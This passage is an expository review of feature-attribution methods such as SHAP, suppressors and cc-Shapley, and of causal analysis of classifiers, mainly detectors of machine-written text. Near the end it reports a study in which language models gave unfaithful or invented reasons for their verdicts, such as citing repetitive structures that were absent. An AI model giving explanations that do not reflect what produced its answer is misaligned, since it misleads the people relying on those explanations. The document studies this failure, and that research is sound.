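Rozenfeld goes further and rejects conditional SHAP entirely. He shows that, with two features, its values are the average of the attributions under two opposite causal assumptions. If $x_1$ affects $x_2$ in the example above, the causal attributions are 1 and 0. If $x_2$ affects $x_1$, they are 0.2 and 0.8. The averages, 0.6 and 0.4, are the conditional values, although at most one of the two assumptions can be true. This is a good reason not to read conditional SHAP values as causal effects, but it doesn't count against reading them as a measure of information, which is all that a claim about the data needs.

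Supporters of conditional SHAP are right that filling in features independently creates inputs that could not exist. Rozenfeld's own example is a model that uses age and whether someone has a driving licence. Marginal SHAP may need the model's score for a child with a licence. The training data contain no such person, so the model extrapolates to produce that score.

Conditional SHAP also has a precise meaning for the data when the detector is as good as possible. If $f(X)=E[Y\mid X]$, then

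$$v(S)=E[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]=E[Y\mid X_S=x_S].$$

The formula no longer contains the detector, and the attributions now divide among the features their total improvement to the best guess about the target. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore count conditional Shapley values as property descriptors and consider the ordinary marginal ones unsuitable for inference. The equation does not hold for a mediocre detector, and the values may then not describe the data well.

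Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but Watson notes that their method assumes independent features, which Lundberg and Lee described as an approximation. Readers often can't tell which version a published chart shows.

### Features that only cancel noise

Both versions of SHAP can give credit to a feature unrelated to the target. Suppose the target $z$ and some noise are independent, and each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first feature measures the target imperfectly, $x_1=z+\text{noise}$, and the second measures only the noise, $x_2=\text{noise}$. The detector $f(x)=x_1-x_2$ then recovers $z$ every time.

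| Target $z$ | Noise | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Score | Marginal SHAP for $x_1$ | Marginal SHAP for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | 2 | 1 | $+1$ | $+2$ | $-1$ |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | 0 | $-1$ | $+1$ | 0 | $+1$ |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | 0 | 1 | $-1$ | 0 | $-1$ |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | $-2$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $-2$ | $+1$ |

In the second row, marginal SHAP gives $x_2$ all of the attribution and $x_1$ none. This would mislead a reader into concluding that $x_2$ reveals the target, when a detector that saw only $x_2$ would be right just half the time. The best detector using only $x_1$ would be right 75% of the time, because it has to guess whenever $x_1=0$. Adding $x_2$ raises this to 100%. A feature like $x_2$, which is unrelated to the target but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature, is called a suppressor variable. A summary chart would not show that $x_2$ is a suppressor either,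 because the average size of the attributions is 1 for both features.

Conditional SHAP splits the credit in the second row equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Someone who knows only that $x_1=0$ can't tell whether $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and neither can someone who knows only that $x_2=-1$. Each expects a score of 0. The two facts together determine a score of 1, so each feature gets $\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=\tfrac12$. This describes the data accurately, because $x_2$ helps to predict $z$ once $x_1$ is known. But most people would take "$x_2$ is important" to mean that $x_2$ is associated with the target on its own.

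Few explanation methods avoid the problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for what many popular methods return in a more general version of this example. Gradients, permutation importance, LIME, counterfactual explanations and both versions of SHAP all assign the suppressor some importance. Keeping only the top-ranked features doesn't solve this, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

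The M-plot, the property descriptor in Laura's example, is one of the few methods that give the suppressor exactly zero. Among inputs with $x_2=-1$, half score $+1$ and half $-1$, so the average is 0, the same as among inputs with $x_2=1$. The pattern method, which uses the covariance between each feature and the detector's output, also gives the suppressor exactly zero. Unlike LIME and marginal SHAP, both methods take into account how features vary together in the data.

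A benchmark confirmed these failures on larger inputs. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) generated artificial images in which known pixels carried information about the class and others carried only noise that overlapped with it. They trained linear classifiers on the images and found that most explanation methods could not distinguish the two kinds of pixel.

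Suppressors also occur outside artificial data. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model needs a patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual. Age then looks important in the explanation even though the disease is equally common at all ages. A protected attribute such as sex can also be a suppressor.

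Haufe and colleagues propose that an attribution method should credit a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. They call this requirement the statistical association property and consider it necessary for most uses of attribution, including checking models, making discoveries and finding out what to change.

$x_2$ does affect the detector's output. The benchmark by Wilming and colleagues accounts for this by listing the features that influence the model ($x_1$ and $x_2$) separately from those related to the target ($x_1$ only). An engineer deciding which sensors to keep needs the first list, because removing $x_2$ lowers the accuracy from 100% to 75%. An explanation that gave $x_2$ no importance would mislead that engineer.

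Haufe and colleagues respond that "using a feature" is ambiguous. If someone adds 1 to $x_2$ alone, the score falls by 1. If the real noise rises by 1, both features rise by 1 and the score stays the same. The detector needs $x_2$ to keep the noise from affecting its score.

The statistical association property is thus a sensible test for explanations meant to be read as claims about the data, but it is too strict for explanations of the detector. Even for the data, it misses features that matter only in combination. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when two switches are in the same position, and each switch is up half the time. Neither switch alone predicts whether the lamp is on, so an explanation with this property would give no credit to either, even though together they determine whether it is on.

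### Why breakfast can look protective

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how a suppressor can lead to bad medical advice. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose $G$ to find out whether the patient has diabetes ($Y=1$) or not ($Y=0$), but the patient has eaten breakfast. Their simplified equation for the glucose reading is

$$G=85+0.4\,C+40\,Y+U,$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrates eaten, with mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and $U$ is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. In this population 15% have diabetes, and breakfast has nothing to do with who has it.

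A patient with a glucose reading of 130 has an 18% chance of diabetes if we know nothing else. The chance rises to 99% if the patient ate very little at breakfast ($C=20$), because the meal can't account for the reading, and falls below 0.1% if the patient ate a lot ($C=100$). Among people with the same reading, those who ate more carbohydrates are therefore less likely to have diabetes. This happens because two independent causes become correlated once we fix their common effect.

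Martin and Haufe compute Shapley values from the true probabilities of diabetes, which is equivalent to conditional SHAP for a perfect detector. For the patient who ate a lot, the value for carbohydrates is

$$\tfrac12(0.15-0.15)+\tfrac12(0.00-0.18)=-0.09.$$

The first bracket is zero because breakfast alone does not help predict diabetes. The second is negative because a large breakfast explains the glucose reading. A summary chart therefore shows high carbohydrate intake on the lower-risk side, as though a large breakfast protected people from diabetes.

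Their remedy changes how the formula treats the other features. When it measures the importance of a feature $X_j$, it no longer treats the other known features $S$ as observations. It treats them as values that somebody has set:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j)=E[Y\mid X_j,do(S)]-E[Y\mid do(S)].$$

Averaging these terms with the usual Shapley weights gives the cc-Shapley value, where "cc" stands for causal context. If somebody sets the glucose level, it no longer depends on breakfast or diabetes, so breakfast gives no information about diabetes and carbohydrates get a value of zero. Breakfast still helps to interpret the glucose reading, but the cc-Shapley value credits this entirely to glucose.

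The same correction matters for features that do raise the risk. In a second simulated example, a model predicts diabetes from glucose, long-term average blood sugar and body mass index. Diabetes is more common in people with a high body mass index, but the ordinary Shapley values for body mass index indicate the opposite because the calculation compares people with the same blood sugar. The cc-Shapley values restore the expected direction. In a real dataset of protein concentrations, higher levels of the protein PKC, considered alone, are associated with slightly higher levels of the target protein. PKC's ordinary Shapley values are mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values agree with the simple association.

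To use the method, an analyst must already know which variables affect which (the causal graph) and must assume that there are no hidden confounders. Software can sometimes work out the graph, for instance when all effects are linear and the noise is not normally distributed, but in general this takes expert knowledge. The computation also grows quickly with the number of features, because each combination of a feature and a context requires training two new models. The method can't be applied directly to images, because the same pixel shows different things in different images.

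Another drawback of cc-Shapley values is that, unlike ordinary Shapley values, they need not add up to the gap between the patient's risk and the average. For the patient who ate a lot, the risk is 0.15 below average, but the cc-Shapley values are 0 for carbohydrates and $-0.06$ for glucose.

A cc-Shapley value isn't a causal effect either, since the method sets the other features but only observes the one it is measuring. Glucose gets a large positive value in patients with unexplained high readings, although raising someone's glucose in this example would not give them diabetes. Martin and Haufe note that an earlier method, do-Shapley, also sets the measured feature, so it gives every feature a value of zero when all the features are effects of the target or unrelated to it. That result is correct for a doctor choosing a treatment but doesn't help anyone understand a diagnosis.

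### How often researchers read explanations as facts about the data

Business researchers often skip these distinctions. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, drawn from three lists of leading business journals, the Web of Science index and the preprint archive SSRN. Human coders classified each paper, a language model also reviewed it, and the team settled any disagreements.

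Of the 181 papers, 94% used SHAP and 13% used LIME; some used both. Nearly all ranked features by importance, and about three quarters reported whether a feature raised or lowered the model's output. Both kinds of result are legitimate descriptions of a model. Wang and colleagues judged that 42.5% of the papers misinterpreted the explanation by presenting such a result as evidence about the real outcome. The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers from leading journals, which implies about 54% among the rest.

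The 42.5% may include some claims that are not causal and some that are true. One of their typical examples is the claim that positive SHAP values show a "facilitative effect" on the outcome, which is plainly causal. Another is only that Shapley values allow researchers to identify and rank the relevant features for an outcome, which could be a loosely worded claim about an association. The objection to the conclusions is that the explanation alone does not support them.

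Wang and colleagues tested how often such conclusions would be right by applying SHAP and LIME to 81 simulated datasets, each with 5,000 cases and a known formula for the outcome. The datasets differed in the number of features, how strongly the features correlated and how complicated the formula was. For each dataset, they searched for the most accurate model and compared its explanations with the formula. They checked whether an increase in a feature moved its attribution and the true outcome in the same direction, and whether the explanation ranked the features in the right order.

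On average, both methods did well, and SHAP was better than LIME at getting the direction right. But both failed badly on some datasets. The correlation between SHAP's ranking and the true one fell to about 0.5 in the worst cases, and LIME's directions were sometimes little better than chance. More accurate models had better explanations. Five percentage points more accuracy went with an increase of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction score, which runs from 0 to 1. Strong correlations between features harmed the explanations most.

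These tests favoured SHAP and LIME in two ways. The simulation computes the outcome from the features, as if the features caused it, while most detectors infer a cause from its effects. Wang and colleagues also derived the true ranking by applying the same explanation method to the true formula, so a fault the method has even with a perfect detector, such as crediting a suppressor, would not lower its ranking score.

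### Equally accurate detectors with different explanations

High accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, because very different detectors can be equally accurate. Suppose two grammar checkers report the same number of mistakes for every essay in a collection. One detector uses the first checker's count, another uses the second's, and their scores match on every essay. Marginal SHAP gives all the credit to the first count for one detector and to the second count for the other. Conditional SHAP splits the credit equally in both cases, because either count reveals the other. The difference is irrelevant to someone studying the essays, but an auditor would want to know which checker the detector depends on, in case an update changes that checker.

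Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) note that models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values. Their tool, *ExplainerPFN*, estimates attributions from inputs and scores alone, for cases where a company won't give access to its model. They trained it on many artificial datasets, each with a small neural network and that network's Shapley values. Its estimates were about as good as those of methods that had seen 2 to 10 real SHAP explanations of the model. They describe these estimates as true to the data rather than to the model. More exactly, each estimate is the average explanation for the kinds of model in the training set that fit the scores, so it can't show that a particular detector does something unusual.

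In practice, equally accurate models also differ in some of their predictions. Statisticians call the existence of many such models the Rashomon effect. For each of 81 datasets, Wang and colleagues took the ten best models they had found, whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another, and ranked each model's features by SHAP. In one dataset with 20 features, one feature ranked first for one model and eleventh for another. On average, a feature's rank varied by about a tenth of the number of features, but some features' ranks varied much more.

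An analyst who explains only one of these models would never notice the disagreement. Wang and colleagues suggest training several and comparing their explanations. In their simulations, agreement between the SHAP rankings had a correlation of 0.79 with how close the rankings were to the truth, while agreement between the models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.09. Agreement between explanations was a much weaker guide to the direction of a feature's influence, with a correlation of 0.33. Averaging the ten models' explanations made SHAP's directions correct more often, but some serious errors remained.

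Agreement between explanations can't rule out a shared mistake, though disagreement is a useful warning. In the noise example, a detector that uses only $x_1$ can be right at most 75% of the time, so any detector that is always right must also use $x_2$. An analyst who trained ten such detectors would find $x_2$ in the explanations of all ten, even though $x_2$ is unrelated to the target.

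## Does an explanation show what causes the detector's own score?

A feature unrelated to the target can still change a detector's score, as $x_2$ does in the noise example. Finding out what changes a score is easier than finding out what causes the target, because an analyst can edit only one part of an input and rerun the detector.

The analyst chooses the edit and the two inputs are otherwise identical, so confounding isn't a problem. If the detector always gives the same input the same score, two runs are enough to measure the effect of one edit on one input.

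*Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2025) describes an edit of this kind from 2020. Google's Vision image-labelling service had labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand a "gun". When someone crudely recoloured the hand in light beige, the label changed to "monocular". Google apologised and revised the system, but denied there was evidence of systemic bias related to skin tone. The edit shows that the recolouring changed this picture's label, but it can't show how common such errors were. The beige patch may also have changed the image's contrast as well as the skin colour.

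### Why an attribution is not the effect of an edit

Marginal SHAP also edits inputs, but it averages over many edits, most of which start from inputs other than the one the reader wants explained.

Suppose a detector gives a text a score of 1 if it has a formulaic opening or a formulaic closing, and 0 if it has neither. One text has both, and the baseline for comparison is a text with neither. If SHAP adds the opening first, the score rises from 0 to 1. If SHAP adds it second, the closing has already raised the score to 1, so the opening adds nothing:

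$$\phi_{\text{opening}}=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.5.$$

The closing gets 0.5 for the same reason. But if the author deletes only one of the two, the other keeps the score at 1. Deleting both lowers the score by 1, so no deletion lowers it by 0.5.

A different detector might give a score of 1 only if the text has both features. A feature then leaves the score unchanged when SHAP adds it first and raises it by 1 when SHAP adds it second, so each feature again gets 0.5.

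| Text | "Either" detector | "Both" detector |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and closing | 1 | 1 |
| Opening only | 1 | 0 |
| Closing only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP value of each feature when both are present | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The explanation of this text is the same for both detectors, but deleting the opening leaves one score at 1 and lowers the other to 0. No one could therefore work out the effect of the deletion from the attributions alone. An analyst can find it by running the detector again on the shortened text, but the protein example has no equivalent test.

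The problem arises because the features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. *Shapley Sets* (2023) explains that the Shapley value divides such interaction effects among the features. In the "either" detector one feature can substitute for the other, while in the "both" detector both are required. Splitting the credit equally is fair in both cases but hides this difference.

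Sarpong and Commey describe marginal SHAP as showing how the prediction would change if someone forced a feature to its baseline value. That is right for a detector that adds up a separate contribution from each feature. But in the "either" detector, forcing one feature to its baseline changes the score by 0, while that feature's SHAP value is 0.5. The panel in NOTAI.AI lets users subtract attributions from the score, which would fail in the same way, because it would give 0.5 when the detector still returns 1.

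A feature can even get credit for raising a score that is zero. Suppose the opening and the closing each occur in half of the reference texts, independently, and the "both" detector scores a text that has only the closing. The score is 0. Someone who knew nothing about the text would expect 0.25, and someone who knew about the closing would expect 0.5, so the closing gets

$$\tfrac12(0.5-0.25)+\tfrac12(0-0)=0.125.$$

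Deleting the closing would not change the score. To raise it, the author would have to add an opening and could leave the closing as it is. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls such a feature irrelevant, because it belongs to no minimal set of changes that would alter the prediction, and argues that giving it a positive Shapley value is misleading. The value is calculated correctly, since a formulaic closing does make a high score more likely when the rest of the text is unknown, but it misleads people who read it as the effect of an edit.

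Edits can mislead too if an auditor makes them one at a time. For the "either" detector, an auditor who deleted the opening, restored it and then deleted the closing would conclude that neither feature matters. Only the scores for all four versions show how the detector works. NOTAI.AI uses 22 features, which would make about four million versions even if each feature could only be present or absent. SHAP condenses the scores for those versions into 22 numbers, which can't preserve all the information in them.

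### Two difficulties with edits

An analyst can rarely change one property of an input alone. For example, inserting grammar mistakes into an essay also makes its wording less predictable, and many detectors of machine-written text measure predictability. If the score falls, the detector may be responding to the mistakes or to the less predictable wording.

Overwriting a single number in the detector's table of features avoids this problem but can create a combination of values that no text could have. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues use features that include the number of tokens, the number of sentences and the average sentence length. A text with 300 tokens in 15 sentences has an average of 20. If an analyst changed the average to 30 and left the two counts unchanged, the three values would be inconsistent. The detector would still return a score, but its training data contained nothing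 similar, so the score might show nothing about how the detector treats real texts.

The analyst could instead join sentences until only ten are left. The result is a real text with an average sentence length of 30, but it also has fewer sentences and less punctuation and is harder to read. Editing the text avoids the impossible inputs that editing the table can produce, but it changes several features instead of one.

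Marginal SHAP also evaluates the detector on unrealistic combinations of feature values, such as a child with a driving licence. Conditional SHAP avoids this but can credit a feature that the detector doesn't use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice between the two a catch-22. Sarpong and Commey mention a variant of marginal SHAP that allows only realistic combinations.

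Whether an edit's side effects matter depends on the question. A student who wants to know whether proofreading would raise her essay's score can proofread it and run the detector again, without needing to know which of the changes affected the score. A researcher who wants to know whether the detector responds to grammar itself needs to compare the edit with a control edit that disturbs the wording about as much without adding mistakes. The researcher can also compare different kinds of mistake, such as wrong verb forms and missing articles, because they are unlikely to have all the same side effects.

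### Separating causes from associations without edits

Sometimes an analyst has only a collection of inputs and the detector's outputs, or can't edit an input convincingly. For example, it is hard to change only the shape of a bird's wing in a photograph. Most explanation tools offer little help in these cases because they are "associational rather than causal", as Gao and Zhao (2025) write in *Counterfactual explanability of black-box prediction models*. Gao and Zhao propose a measure based on counterfactual outcomes, inspired by how twin studies estimate a trait's heritability.

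Sani and colleagues use causal discovery, which infers possible causal structures from associations. They want explanations that use features people can name, such as wing shape, even though the detector receives only pixels. Changing one background pixel usually has no effect on the prediction, but changing the whole background may change it completely.

Sani and colleagues first train a detector and record its output $\hat Y$ for each image. They then give an algorithm called FCI a table of these outputs and the named features of each image. FCI starts with every pair of variables connected. It removes a connection when a statistical test finds the two variables independent, either overall or among cases that are alike in some other variables. The only causal knowledge that Sani and colleagues add is that the output can't affect the image.

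In the third step they read the resulting graph. An arrow from a feature to the output marks a cause of the output, and an arrow with a circle at its tail marks a possible cause. A double-headed arrow means that the feature and the output are associated only because something unmeasured affects both. The last case matters because people choose the list of features and may leave out one that the detector uses. Ordinary causal versions of SHAP assume that no such feature is missing, and Sani and colleagues show that these methods can assign zero to a feature that does affect the output.

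Sani and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 simulated images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. Vertical bars and circles made a response more likely. Rectangles did not, but they appeared more often in images with circles or horizontal bars. A neural network learnt to predict the response from the pixels and was right for 81% of 2,000 new images. The researchers then ran the FCI algorithm without the information about circles. It correctly marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the network's output and connected rectangles to the output with a double-headed arrow, a sign that a relevant feature was missing.

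FCI can rule out rectangles as a cause of the output without data on circles. In the simulation, horizontal bars are not associated with the output among images with the same vertical bars. They would be if rectangles affected the output, because horizontal bars make rectangles more likely.

The first real application was to a network that sorted bird photographs into nine groups and was right for about 87% of test images. Sani and colleagues ran FCI on 50 resampled versions of the data, using 26 human-annotated features. Wing shape and wing pattern were most consistently identified as causes or possible causes, while wing colour was not. SHAP and LIME highlighted parts of the bird's body in the same photographs, but these highlights don't help distinguish wing shape from wing pattern because both are in the same place.

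The second application was a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with about 75% accuracy. The features were seven findings from radiologists' reports. Three were stable possible causes of the output: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration and effusion (fluid around the lungs). Masses and nodules were not among them.

Sani and colleagues find the X-ray results reassuring because the three findings are relevant to pneumonia. But plausibility is weak evidence about a detector, since the correct explanation of a flawed detector would look implausible. The dataset is also small, with 120 pneumonia images and 119 others. All the others came from patients whose reports listed no findings, so any image in the dataset with one of the seven findings is a pneumonia case. Choosing images this way may have created some of the associations that FCI analysed.

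The method also assumes faithfulness, which fails if two influences cancel out so exactly that a cause looks independent of the output. It assumes too that the statistical tests are reliable, which is harder to achieve with few images. Most such algorithms have trouble with features that determine one another, such as the number of words, the number of sentences and the average sentence length in a text. If the data can't rule out confounding, FCI may not identify any definite causes. *Explaining Model Behavior with Global Causal Analysis* applies the same idea to text, using a classifier of sentiment in Reddit comments and features such as the number of tokens and the presence of male words.

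### Evidence from inside a language model

An analyst with access to a model's internal activations can edit those instead of the input. Joshi and colleagues use a language model's refusal of harmful requests to show which conclusions different kinds of internal evidence support.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from one layer's activations | The layer contains information about refusal | The layer computes refusal |
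| Replacing or removing these activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the effect will hold for new kinds of prompt |
| For one harmful prompt that the model answered, a particular change makes it refuse | This change would have produced a refusal in this case | The same change would work for other prompts |

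Ablation, which means removing a feature or component, has the same weakness as deleting a feature from a text. If either of two components is enough to produce a refusal, ablating one has no effect, although both can cause refusals.

The third row is a counterfactual claim about a single case. Joshi and colleagues consider such claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision when nobody has observed the intervention. In a fixed model, though, an analyst can often carry out the intervention by rerunning the same prompt with the changed activations. Interpreting the change is harder. For example, if sentiment and topic always vary together in the available texts, no analysis of those texts can isolate a feature for sentiment alone, so an analyst who edits the supposed sentiment feature may also be editing the topic.

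Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether SHAP identifies the internal features that affect a model's behaviour. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder that represents one layer's activations with 32,768 features. They trained two probes on these features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and used SHAP to explain the probes' scores. The linear probe was right 76% of the time, and the other, a small neural network that used only 116 features, was right 74% of the time.

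To measure causal effects, they set features to zero (ablation) or added to them (steering), then recorded how much more strongly GPT-2 favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Across the 116 features, the size of the average SHAP value correlated with the size of the steering effect at 0.26 for the linear probe and 0.28 for the neural one. For direction, the correlations were $-0.05$ and $-0.16$, neither clearly different from zero. The linear probe's raw weights predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41.

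The formula for linear SHAP explains the failure on direction. A feature's average SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its average in the explained sentences and its average in the reference sentences. Here both sets were random samples from the same collection of reviews, so the size and sign of the difference were mostly due to chance.

SHAP values for individual sentences avoid this averaging and predicted the direction of effects better. In ablation tests limited to features active in the sentence, their correlations with the direction of the effect were weak, at 0.14 and 0.09, while those for the averages were negative, at $-0.31$ and $-0.44$. The averages predicted the size of effects better, at least for the neural probe, where their correlation was 0.37, compared with 0.08 for the individual values.

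SHAP and two gradient-based methods agreed with one another far more closely than with the measured effects. For the neural probe, the correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them identifies the causes.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested pairs of sentences that differed by a known edit. They either added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted the only word that expressed sentiment. They then checked whether attributions could identify the internal features that the edit had changed. SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time after an addition but 52% of the time after a deletion, barely better than guessing. They suggest that a deletion causes small changes in many features, each too slight to detect.

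SHAP may have explained the probes correctly despite these results. The attributions explained a probe's score, while the interventions measured GPT-2's choice between two words, and a probe can use information that doesn't affect that choice. For the linear probe, the SHAP calculation was exact, so calculation error can't explain the poor match. The study does show that explaining a probe is an unreliable way to find out what causes the output of the model it reads from, at least for one small model, one layer and one task.

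### Reading a contribution as advice

People can't tell from the sign of an attribution which way to change a feature, and the sign can flip when only the reference population changes. In an example from *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025), the score is $x_1-x_2^2$ and a person has $x_1=16$ and $x_2=4$. The SHAP value of $x_2$ is the average of $x_2^2$ in the reference population minus this person's $x_2^2$, which is 16. If $x_2$ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, the average is 13 and the SHAP value is $-3$. If the range is 2 to 8, the average is 28 and the SHAP value is $+12$. In both cases a small increase in $x_2$ lowers the score by about 8 points per unit, so someone who raised $x_2$ because its SHAP value was $+12$ would get a lower score.

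Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people about credit applications, and four of them made this kind of mistake. Three of the nine, including two of those four, used the contributions to decide what the applicant should change.

The participants did better with an individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which shows the results of edits. The plot is a curve showing how one applicant's score changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. All nine participants correctly read from the curve whether raising the feature would raise the score. But all nine also used the curve's shape to judge how important the feature had been for the current score, which an ICE plot doesn't show.

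In the follow-up study, some questions couldn't be answered from the chart, and participants could reply that they couldn't tell. Those who saw a SHAP chart with a short note about its meaning recognised only 28.7% of these questions. People who had practised with a chatbot that explained the chart's limits recognised 49.7%, and those whose chatbot had also offered a more suitable chart recognised 65.7%. The last group, who no longer had the chatbot during the test, still missed about a third of these questions.

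### Explanations that language models write about their own verdicts

A language model can explain a detector in words, which are easier to read than a chart. In NOTAI.AI, one model turns SHAP attributions into sentences, and two other models checked 500 of these explanations. Of the explanations each model successfully judged, one rated 98.6% as faithful to the evidence supplied and the other rated 94.5%. These ratings measure whether the words match the attributions, so an explanation can be rated faithful even if the attribution it reports differs from the effect of editing the text.

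A language model used as a detector can give a verdict and a reason without any attributions. Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *I know myself better, but not really greatly*, asked six language models whether a text was by a human or a machine and why. Three annotators judged the explanations for samples of 100 texts. GPT-4o, the best detector on average, correctly identified 78 of 100 human texts, but the annotators rejected its explanations for 37 of those 78. It correctly identified 64 of 100 machine texts, and the annotators rejected its explanations for 13 of those 64.

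Most rejected explanations cited features that don't distinguish human from machine writing, such as technical vocabulary or emotional depth. When the three models analysed in detail gave correct verdicts, such features accounted for at least 88% of the faulty explanations. Invented features accounted for 2% to 6%, and for 10% to 19% when the verdict was also wrong. In one such case, a model cited repetitive sentence structures in a text that had none.

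Ji and colleagues report that allowing the models to answer "undecided" reduced the share of faulty explanations by 13.3%. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones may write better explanations. But an explanation can be more convincing without describing more accurately what produced the verdict.

The annotators judged whether an explanation justified the verdict, not whether the stated reason led to it. GPT-4o mistook 36 of the 100 machine texts for human ones, and the annotators accepted its explanations for 8 of these wrong verdicts. Ji and colleagues report that such explanations contained the right reasoning but came with the wrong label.

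One model labelled a text beginning "The book were interesting" as machine-written. Its explanation was that machines typically make such mistakes. Ji and colleagues reject this reason because human texts are more likely to contain grammatical errors, but the model may still have relied on the errors. To find out, an analyst could correct the grammar and run the model again. If the verdict changed to human, the correction would have caused the change. If the verdict stayed the same, the errors weren't necessary for it, but they might have been enough on their own, as either feature is in the "either" detector.

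## How can explanations expose a detector that relies on the wrong signals?

A feature can be useful to a detector without causing the target. Fever is an effect of infection, but it is a stable correlate, meaning that it still predicts infection wherever people use the detector. A shortcut predicts the target in the training data but not where people use the detector. Attributions can't distinguish stable correlates from shortcuts, because both may get large values if the detector uses both.

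Someone who knows where the data came from can still become suspicious when an explanation highlights a feature that has little to do with the target. They can then test the detector on data in which the feature and the target are no longer correlated. Researchers have done this with detectors of machine-written text, lies and lung disease, though sometimes the detector failed a test first and the explanation came later.

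### Machine-written text

Pudasaini and colleagues wanted to know whether text detectors recognise machine authorship or only the peculiarities of a dataset. They measured 38 features, including the number of paragraphs, the variety of the vocabulary and how much a text shrinks when compressed (the gzip ratio). They used two collections, PAN CLEF, with 23,707 training texts, and COLING, with 610,767 from more varied sources and more language models. For each collection, an automatic procedure dropped the least useful features one at a time until 30 remained. The researchers trained four kinds of classifier on each collection.

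SHAP gave very different explanations for the two collections. Part-of-speech diversity dominated in PAN, while paragraph count and the gzip ratio ranked highest in COLING. Even equally accurate detectors trained on the same data can rank features differently, so Pudasaini and colleagues go too far when they argue that a detector of authorship itself would rely on the same features everywhere. But the difference was a good reason to test each detector on the other collection.

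They scored the detectors by F1 (maximum 100), which is high only if a detector flags most machine-written texts and most of the texts it flags are machine-written.

| Classifier | PAN to PAN | PAN to COLING | COLING to COLING | COLING to PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 97.34 | 76.59 | 76.79 | 78.05 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 96.94 | 67.23 | 78.53 | 78.56 |
| Random forest (decision trees) | 95.82 | 74.86 | 80.25 | 79.95 |
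| Logistic regression | 95.48 | 76.53 | 75.50 | 82.84 |

The XGBoost detector trained on PAN scored 96.94 on PAN but only 67.23 on COLING. Detectors trained on COLING did about as well on PAN as on COLING, or better. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that these detectors may have learned more general patterns from COLING's varied texts, or that COLING is simply the harder dataset.

There is a less flattering explanation. About 64% of the PAN texts are machine-written, so a program that flagged every text would have an F1 of

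$$\frac{2\times0.64\times1}{0.64+1}\approx0.78,$$

or 78 on the scale of the table. On COLING it would score about 77. The XGBoost detector's 67.23 is therefore worse than flagging everything, and most scores of the COLING detectors are little better, even at home. The random forest trained on COLING flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts in a test sample, or 74%. Much of its apparent success on PAN may come from flagging nearly everything there too.

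The same problem affects a test on texts from language models released after both collections. The best PAN detector missed 23.25% of the texts by GPT-5.2 but under 1% of those by DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best COLING detector missed 18.40% of Gemini's texts and about 3.5% of the others'. Each detector did worst on a model whose texts the other rarely missed, which suggests that neither has found a signature common to all models. The test contained no human texts, so a detector could score well on it by flagging too much.

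The features' average values help explain why detectors perform poorly on new datasets. Each cell below gives the human average, then the machine average. The researchers used Ghostbuster only for testing.

| Feature | PAN | COLING | Ghostbuster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio (different words divided by all words) | 0.555 / 0.590 | 0.626 / 0.608 | 0.494 / 0.494 |
| Discourse markers per text | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.38 / 0.55 | 2.13 / 1.38 |
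| Reading ease | 64.3 / 43.3 | 78.2 / 72.1 | 82.1 / 69.8 |
| Variation in sentence length | 14.7 / 8.6 | 8.9 / 7.9 | 7.6 / 6.1 |

Machine texts have a more varied vocabulary than human texts in PAN but a less varied one in COLING. Discourse markers (connecting words such as "however") are more common in human texts in PAN but in machine texts in COLING. A detector that learnt either pattern from one collection would treat it as evidence for the wrong class in the other. Reading ease and variation in sentence length differ between human and machine texts in the same direction in all three collections, so they are better candidates for stable correlates. But the gap in reading ease is 21 points in PAN and only 6 in COLING.

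The human and machine texts differ in more than authorship. Much of PAN's human writing is fiction, including books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old works, and some comes from people whom researchers asked to disguise their style. COLING's human texts come from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit, WikiHow and scientific preprints. Unless the machine texts match the human ones in genre, source, period and length, a detector can do well by recognising any of these differences.

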